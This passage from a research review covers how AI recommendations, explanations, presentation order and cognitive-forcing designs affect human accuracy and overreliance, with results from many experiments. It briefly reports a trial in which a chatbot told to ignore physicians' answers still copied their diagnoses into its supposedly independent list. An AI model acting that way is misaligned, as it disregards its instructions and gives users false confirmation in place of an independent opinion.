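The groups differed in their criterion, *c*, the amount of evidence people need before saying yes. It was 1.16 in the group without AI and lower by 0.19 with a recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tool. It was lower by 0.09 with the exploration tool alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy alone would not reveal it.

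"Hidden" is fair, but "bias" is harder to defend, because the recommendations made people less biased in the usual sense of signal detection theory. A neutral criterion is 0, and people working alone were very cautious, at 1.16. They said there was no theme unless they had strong evidence for one, and must have missed many real themes. Recommendations moved people towards neutral, although even the group with the largest shift remained cautious, at about 0.82.

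Suppose, for example, that people's sensitivity (*d′*) is 1, and that they judge 100 puzzles with a theme and 100 without one. With a criterion of 1.16, they find about 25 of the themes and report about 5 that aren't there. With a criterion of 0.82, they find about 37 and falsely report about 9, which makes roughly eight fewer mistakes in all. The lower criterion is worse only if a false report does nearly three times as much harm as a missed theme.

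False reports may well be that harmful when forensic analysts identify suspects, the example with which Benk and Miller begin. A false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, so a cautious standard is sensible there and a tool that lowers it is a concern. False reports in the puzzles had no such consequences, so the experiment shows that recommendations can change people's standards but doesn't show that the change is harmful.

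The evidence that the exploration tool protects people's standards is also weaker than it first appears. The 95% confidence interval for its effect is about −0.21 to +0.03, and the interval for a plain recommendation is about −0.31 to −0.07. These overlap considerably, so the two aids may not differ much. The exploration tool differs more clearly from a recommendation with an explanation.

Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were better at detecting themes, but their criteria were similar to everyone else's. They conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but all the participants were lay people. Being good at word puzzles is not much like having professional training, which often teaches people how much evidence to require.

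The average criterion also combines responses to "yes" and "no" advice, so it can fall even when people respond sensibly to both. To find out whether recommendations distort judgment, researchers would need to separate these responses and tell participants how heavily to weigh each kind of error. They could then compare the criterion people use with the correct one.

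## Adding explanations to a recommendation

Unlike explanation-only aids, most AI systems that give reasons also give the answer. Researchers have made two opposed predictions about how adding reasons affects reliance. The first is that overreliance should fall because reasons expose errors. For example, a doctor who sees that a model diagnosed pneumonia from a mark at the edge of the X-ray can reject the diagnosis. The second is that reasons make people accept the answer more often, whether it is right or wrong, because people may take a fluent argument as a sign of competence. Adding reasons would then have an effect like raising the degree of automation.

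In the earlier notation, *g* is the accuracy gained when the AI is right, and *h* is the accuracy lost when it is wrong. An explanation that exposes the AI's errors lowers *h*, while one that persuades people to follow the AI raises both. Gains and losses can cancel out, so average accuracy alone can't show which effect an explanation had.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) were the first to state the problem clearly. Several experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. But in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people using it, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would also have raised their accuracy.

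Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers classified 50 reviews, of either beer or books, as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people. One group worked without the AI, one saw its answer and a confidence score, and the others also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

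Showing people the AI's answer and confidence score was enough for complementary performance, meaning that they were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks.

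Explanations of the AI's answer left average accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions about the same, because they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain in accuracy on its right answers is enough to offset a loss of about 5 points on its wrong ones.

On book reviews, by contrast, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and that the feedback after each review taught them to be wary. This is plausible, but the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set, so quirks of a few reviews could also explain the difference. The researchers report significance tests for overall accuracy but not for accuracy split by whether the AI was right.

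Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Phrases a researcher chose by hand worked no better than phrases chosen by software. Another version added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI must still find the right answer.

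People may also use explanations for purposes other than checking the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 said they had used them to check the reasoning, while 29 said they had used them to read faster.

### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice about effort. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the task. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

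In a simplified version of the argument, suppose the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases, catching an error is worth *v*, and checking costs *k* in time and effort. Checking pays when

*q* × *v* > *k*.

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth up to 1 cent. A good explanation reduces the effort of checking (*k*), but a more accurate AI has a lower error rate (*q*), so people may stop reading even good explanations as the AI improves.

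Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied task difficulty. The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares. This matches the account's prediction, because following a line is much easier than searching a maze that large.

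The next experiment made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions ("left, up, right"). People followed wrong advice more often with the directions than with the line, and about as often as with no explanation, so the directions didn't seem to make the advice more persuasive either.

A small exploratory experiment did the opposite and coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group followed the AI's wrong advice. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people will reject advice when the error is obvious.

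The researchers then varied the reward in an experiment with 114 people, who each solved some of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent and the others for 50 cents. People overrelied less when the bonus was larger. But in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, a bonus did not make people less likely to follow wrong verdicts, perhaps because checking a claim takes much more work than following a line.

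These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Few explanations of machine-learning predictions let people check the answer this way. A heat map can highlight the correct part of a lung when the diagnosis is wrong, and a faulty heat map doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong. Even the obviously faulty heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians gave no detectable protection.

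### The average effect across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. All the studies used classification tasks and compared separate groups of people. People who saw an AI's output with an explanation did better than people without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw the output without an explanation by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the smaller difference is an improvement of less than 1 point.

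Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how it assigned people to groups and whether it reported results selectively. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

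The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The estimate was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. Haag argues that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type. The maze results are consistent with this, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

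An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles and estimated the added effect of explanations at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The estimate has hardly changed since then, but the new studies have ruled out a large average benefit.

Haag's meta-analysis did not separate right advice from wrong advice. An average near zero could therefore mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, as they did on the beer reviews.

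### Transparency and confidence scores

Human-factors researchers study a similar question under the name "transparency", meaning information about how automation works and why it recommends something. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed little more than how the aid ranked the importance of speed, fuel and avoiding detection. In the other half, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had factored in. If the aid had not factored in the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a careful user could find the mistake.

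Students used the extra detail mainly to confirm good advice. Among those who got no confidence information, acceptance of correct recommendations rose from 85% to 91%, while rejection of wrong ones barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Students also decided faster and reported a lower workload.

The same students had been right on 84% of practice missions without the aid. If that is a fair baseline, greater transparency raised *g* from about 1 point to 7 and left *h* at 11 or 12, which lowered the aid's break-even reliability from about 92% to 61%. These figures are rough because the practice missions were few and came first. They still show how an explanation can make an aid worth using without making its errors less harmful.

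Transparency also made people readier to agree with the aid, which Tatasciore and colleagues warn is a bias. The criterion for accepting a recommendation, *c*, moved from −0.23 to −0.40, where a negative value means a readiness to agree. Some readiness is justified, though, because the aid is right three times out of four. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best criterion is ln(0.25/0.75)/*d′*, or about −0.50 at the students' sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.18, so the shift moved them closer to it.

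About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained as 90% or 60%. This label changed how readily students agreed with the aid, but it didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones and had no overall effect on accuracy. When the aid was highly confident, students accepted more of its right recommendations (91% compared with 87%) but caught fewer of its wrong ones (64% compared with 74%).

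Confidence information can help more when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues point to an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots with confidence information followed wrong advice less often. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule. When low-confidence advice is still right 60% of the time, a person needs some other way to find the errors.

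Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence scores. Their 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid whose recommended turns were correct 75% of the time. The half who saw a confidence score with each recommendation followed 76.2% of the correct recommendations and 60.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for the other half. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

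The confidence scores also varied less than the aid's reliability. On the hardest problems, the aid displayed scores of 65% to 69% and was right 59% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75% to 80% and was always right. Students in both groups already followed the aid less on hard problems than on easy ones, so they may have learned little from the scores that they hadn't worked out from the problems and the feedback.

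The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Students using the vehicle display saw calculations they could compare with the map and had up to 25 seconds to decide, while students using the ship display saw an added number they could not check and had eight seconds to respond. In both studies, confidence information alone did not improve overall performance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that scores for how similar two faces were helped no more overall than a plain verdict of "match" or "mismatch".

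Pharmer and colleagues do report a benefit from another kind of transparency. In a separate experiment, they told 72 students that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. These students accepted 61% of correct recommendations to turn left against the usual rule, compared with 48% in an earlier study. But the aid in the earlier study used a different algorithm that ignored the rules, so the explanation may not have caused the increase. The paper also contains contradictory statements about whether steering was safer as a result.

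### Reasons that people can check

Language models can now write an explanation for almost any answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such explanations on LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose ten questions of which it got six right. There were 20 people in each group:

| Help | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
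|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped in both situations, so there was no trade-off here. The group that saw them was also the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the gain on wrong answers is less certain, because each person saw only four wrong answers and the paper gives identical test statistics for the two measures, which is probably a copying error.

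The experts' explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues. For that study, a researcher shortened the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option to make it look reasonable. ChatGPT's reasons for a wrong answer may have contained a misreading that people could find by rereading the question, though Cohen and colleagues didn't test this.

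Language-model explanations did not help people solve visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing piece of a pattern. People who got explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who got probabilities instead accepted 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. The explanations may have persuaded people to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, but the differences could be due to chance, and the two groups got their advice from different models. In another experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they saw an explanation, though only the explanation made them more confident.

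The tasks may differ partly because their explanations take different amounts of effort to check. A reader can compare an argument about a short text with the text itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture, as with the written directions for the mazes.

An explanation is therefore most likely to reduce the harm from wrong advice when people have a reason to check the advice and can find the flaw in a wrong answer more easily than they could solve the problem. It is likely to increase the harm when it makes wrong answers sound as convincing as right ones. Designers can test which kind they have by giving people explanations of both right and wrong answers and measuring how accurately and quickly they tell right from wrong.

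In the main experiments by Bansal, Vasconcelos, Tatasciore, Cohen and their colleagues, the AI was wrong in 16% to 40% of cases. Where errors are rarer, people may check less, even if they can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

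## Asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's

Another approach changes when people see the AI's output instead of adding an explanation to it. In an AI-first protocol, a radiologist opens an X-ray with the AI's findings already next to it. In a human-first protocol, the radiologist reads the X-ray alone and records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's diagnosis and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Designers hope that people who have already worked through a case will find it easier to notice when the AI is wrong.

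Both protocols have the same degree of automation, and a perfectly rational person would reach the same conclusion in either order because the total evidence is the same. Any effect of order must therefore come from the person, who may examine a case less thoroughly after seeing an answer or give one of the two opinions too much weight.

### Two anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. In AI-first work, people start from the AI's answer and may not move far enough from it when the evidence points elsewhere. In human-first work, they start from their own answer, and changing it means reopening a case that felt finished and accepting that they were wrong. A human-first protocol therefore replaces a source of overreliance on the AI with a source of underreliance.

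In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Ratings of products such as a dog leash have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order leads to better judgments.

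Early comparisons on tasks with a right answer had mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes three of these comparisons, all with lay people. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people judged first, an earlier study by Fogliato found no difference, and Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice in the "update" condition, where people judged first.

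### Right and wrong advice in each order

Fogliato and colleagues then tested professionals, asking 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

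When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. Almost all of the difference was in findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% versus 65%). For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists in both groups took more care over them.

Overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group, but these figures say little. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing at all would have been right 93% of the time. It is more useful to separate right advice from wrong advice, which Fogliato and colleagues did for the findings that radiologists seldom disagree about:

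| Accuracy | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

This pattern matches the routine-failure trade-off, although the degree of automation was the same in both groups. The differences are small, and with so few radiologists either could be due to chance. If the estimates are accurate, radiologists are more accurate when they see the AI's judgment first, provided the AI is right more than about two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings.

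The human-first group hardly used the AI. Its members changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Their final accuracy must therefore be within one percentage point of their unaided accuracy. They did better with wrong advice mainly because they ignored most advice, and they did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. They found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. The extra step did not detectably lengthen the work, which took an average of about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

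Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied a task where wrong advice had a larger effect. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave an assessment, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The AI-first group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. The human-first group took the same two steps in reverse order.

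In the case where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly on their own, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group. The human-first group had not yet seen the AI's assessment, so this gap measures the harm from wrong advice rather than the benefit of judging first. Once the human-first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2% were correct. The AI-first group scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

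The comparison for correct advice has the same limitation. In the AI-first group, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of the human-first group, who had not yet seen the AI's assessments.

Only 10 of the 74 people in the human-first group and 15 of the 76 in the AI-first group adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Most of the others who got the case wrong at this step chose "medium", so counting only agreement with the AI would have missed much of the harm.

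A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, gave similar results. On the three cases the AI assessed wrongly, the human-first group's own judgments were 9 to 10 points closer to the witness statements, on a 100-point scale, than the AI-first group's. This advantage disappeared after the human-first group saw the AI's assessments, when 31.3% of them got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the AI-first group. On the cases the AI assessed correctly, the two groups' own judgments did not differ significantly.

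Having their own answer therefore protected the radiologists so much that the AI was nearly useless to them, but it protected Agudo and colleagues' participants very little. Expertise may explain the difference, since the radiologists were doing their normal job and had a median of nine years' experience, while the other participants were lay people acting as judges.

### Working against the clock

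Human-first protocols require two decisions per case, which matters more when people are in a hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which people used rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that people could check against the rules.

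In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a clock that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| Help | Time pressure | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| AI-first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
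| Human-first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, the AI-first group was faster than the human-first group and followed more bad recommendations, but the two groups scored about the same. Order made no significant difference to any measure in the table when there was no time pressure.

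Part of the reason is that overreliance did not lower scores much here. Under time pressure, the AI-first group followed 15 percentage points more of the bad recommendations. Bad recommendations made up 40% of all recommendations, so the difference comes to about six extra bad choices per 100 puzzles. Each bad choice lost at most half a point if the medicine was inferior and one point if it was wrong, so six would lose at most 3 to 6 points. The actual gap between the groups' scores was only 2 points. The AI-first group may have made up the rest by accepting more of the right recommendations, though a gap this small could also be due to chance.

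The difference in speed had a larger effect on how much people got done. At these rates, a person in the AI-first group would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while a person in the human-first group would finish about 22 puzzles and score about 17. In an emergency department with a queue of patients, the extra speed could outweigh the additional errors, unless those errors were especially dangerous. But the experiment may exaggerate the difference in speed, because the human-first group got 20 more seconds on the clock to reconsider after seeing the AI's recommendation.

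Time pressure may also anchor people more strongly to whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time were less tied to the AI's answer, and experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to revise their own answers usually relied on the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues' own results fit only the first finding. Time pressure significantly raised overreliance in the AI-first group, from 41% to 59%, but did not lower it in the human-first group, where it went from 36% to 44%.

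The better order may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at people who got a random mix of AI-first help, human-first help and no help. Under time pressure, those who tended to follow bad advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they gave their own answer first. The rest were about equally accurate in either order, but faster when they saw the advice first.

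### Doctors and language models

More recent studies with doctors also disagree about which order is better. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who got AI advice together with the clinical information, physicians who got it after an initial diagnosis, and physicians without AI. It reports that those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and those without AI the least. The physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them, so they were not just ignoring the AI as the veterinary radiologists had. They had processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning.

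The physicians in that experiment had to think aloud, which may itself have made them consider the AI's reasons. Answering first doesn't guarantee that people consider those reasons, since people who decided first in the nutrition experiment learned no more than people who were told only whether their answers were right.

A randomised trial found a small difference in the other direction. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, the model analysed each case before the physician answered. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the chat with the case. The model could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising both.

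Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group averaged 75% on their initial answers, written without AI, and the model alone averaged 87%. On the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the model's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points.

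In the human-first group of Everett and colleagues' study, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's answer. The study did not separate cases by whether the model was right, so this is the closest available measure. These physicians were far more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because the system critiqued their answers in writing and the researchers required them to keep or change each one.

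The trial also showed that the order can change the AI's answer, a problem specific to chatbots. The researchers had instructed the model to ignore the physician's answers when forming its own, but it did not always do so. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled human-first cases, compared with 1 of 29 AI-first cases. A second opinion that copies the first is less likely to correct it, and a physician may take the agreement as confirmation. To prevent this, a hospital could have the model analyse the case before anyone enters an answer, and keep the result hidden until the physician has finished.

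Doctors who seldom abandon their own correct answers can still miss much of the benefit of a more accurate AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians with AI suggestions had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without them. Those with suggestions seldom gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But the model, GPT-5, scored 77.1% on its own, almost 20 points more than the clinicians it assisted. The trial did not vary whether clinicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestions, so it can't show whether seeing them first would have narrowed the gap.

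### Letting a second person settle disagreements

If people are poor at deciding when to change their minds, a system can be designed so that they don't have to. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with one such design, the hybrid confirmation tree. In it, a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides between them, also without seeing the AI's answer. At least one person has therefore reached each final answer independently.

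The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten of their datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled average of about 4.5. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, the tree is better if the AI is right more than 11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9), or about 53%, of the time. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

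The difference comes from how each method handles disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In about 13, it was the other way round. Advised people, as their reliance scores showed, adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows what this means for the 34 disagreements, alongside two simpler rules:

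| How the disagreement is settled | Right answers when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person never changes their answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person decides after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The person always adopts the AI's answer | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Someone who never changes their answer resists all the wrong advice but ends up with the fewest right answers. Resistance helps only in the 13 cases where the AI is wrong, and it hurts in the 21 where the AI is right. If people became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer in both situations, they would gain 2.1 right answers and lose 1.3. Greater resistance improves the total only if people can apply it selectively to wrong advice.

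The advised people were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong, and they were strongly inclined to reject both. They adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. In signal detection theory, if adopting right advice is a hit and adopting wrong advice is a false alarm, these rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4 and a criterion (*c*) of about 0.6.

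The table also shows that the second person was no more accurate on disagreements than a rule of always following the AI. On these averages, the tree therefore does better than advice but no better than the AI alone. It gets people to about the same accuracy as the AI while a person still approves every decision, which matters where the law or professional rules require human judgment.

Compared with people working unaided, the tree gained 15.9 points when the AI was right and lost 17.2 when it was wrong. With ordinary advice, the gain and the loss were both between 5 and 6 points. Nobody in the tree sees the AI's answer before judging, so automation bias can't explain why its gains and losses are larger. The losses arise because the AI's answer counts as a vote, and because the cases it gets wrong are often hard for the second person too. Larger gains when the AI is right and larger losses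 when it is wrong are therefore not enough to show that people have stopped thinking for themselves.

The tree also uses more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset, while the advised people worked alone. Some of the improvement may come from the second person rather than from keeping the judgments separate. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a small study of students solving logic puzzles, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that discussion with peers improved performance more than AI did. A fairer test would compare the tree with an advised person who could also consult a colleague in the same number of cases.

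The tree's accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree was 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, depending on the first person's skill. With one from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate. The tree was also less accurate than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance. A hospital that used the tree would do best to let junior doctors read every scan and reserve its most accurate readers for the disagreements.

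Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards by pairing up the answers of people who had judged the same cases alone, so nobody in these datasets worked in one. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and so that the case was probably difficult, and might look at it more carefully. The tiebreaker would also see a much larger share of hard cases than the people whose answers Berger and colleagues used.

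## Cognitive forcing: making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is a family of designs in which accepting advice takes some effort. People may have to answer before they see the AI's output, wait for the advice, click to request it or answer a question about it. Unlike an information-only aid, these designs don't lower the degree of automation. The AI still analyses the whole case and recommends an answer, but a radiologist can't accept "pneumonia" the moment the case opens. Researchers sometimes count explanation-only aids as forcing too, but those do lower the degree of automation, because they leave out the recommendation.

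### Checklists and time-outs in medicine

Cognitive forcing came from medicine and aviation. It is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic recognition of familiar patterns (System 1) and slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, System 1 is the default, and System 2 takes over when the stakes are high or the case is complex. A doctor who recognises a common rash at a glance is using System 1 and is usually right, but can make a mistake when a case only looks familiar. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* notes that missed diagnoses often happen because the doctor never considered the correct diagnosis or settled on a wrong one too early.

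A forcing function interrupts System 1 at the moment of decision. For example, a diagnostic time-out makes the doctor stop and reconsider before acting, and a checklist can require the doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes a checklist by Graber and colleagues (2014) that opens with ten reflective questions for spotting situations where a diagnostic error is likely.

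Cognitive forcing tools may not work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases designed to induce bias. PSNet's 2019 summary of the trial, published under the same title, reports that the doctors thought the tool was effective but were no more accurate with it. Two other papers report negative results in their titles: *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* and a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*.

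Cognitive forcing may be more likely to work when doctors evaluate AI advice than when they reconsider their own diagnosis, because an AI's recommendation gives them a specific claim to compare with the evidence. Without one, they may have nothing new to consider.

### The founding experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea with 199 online workers in the United States. Participants saw pictures of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

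A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate. People could catch this error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the picture.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. One of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the same explanation but delayed it:

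- *On demand:* people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Update:* people made their own choice first and could then change it.
- *Wait:* people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, three of which came with wrong advice. One of the conditions had no AI, which provides the unaided baseline that many experiments on wrong advice lack.

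| Measure | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not raise overall accuracy. Across all meals, people with forcing designs scored 57% on one measure and 33% on the other, compared with 56% and 35% for people given ordinary explanations, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When the AI's advice was wrong, people given ordinary explanations did 41 points worse at finding the main source of carbohydrate than people without AI. Forcing narrowed that gap by 19 points, but people with forcing designs still did much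 worse than people without AI.

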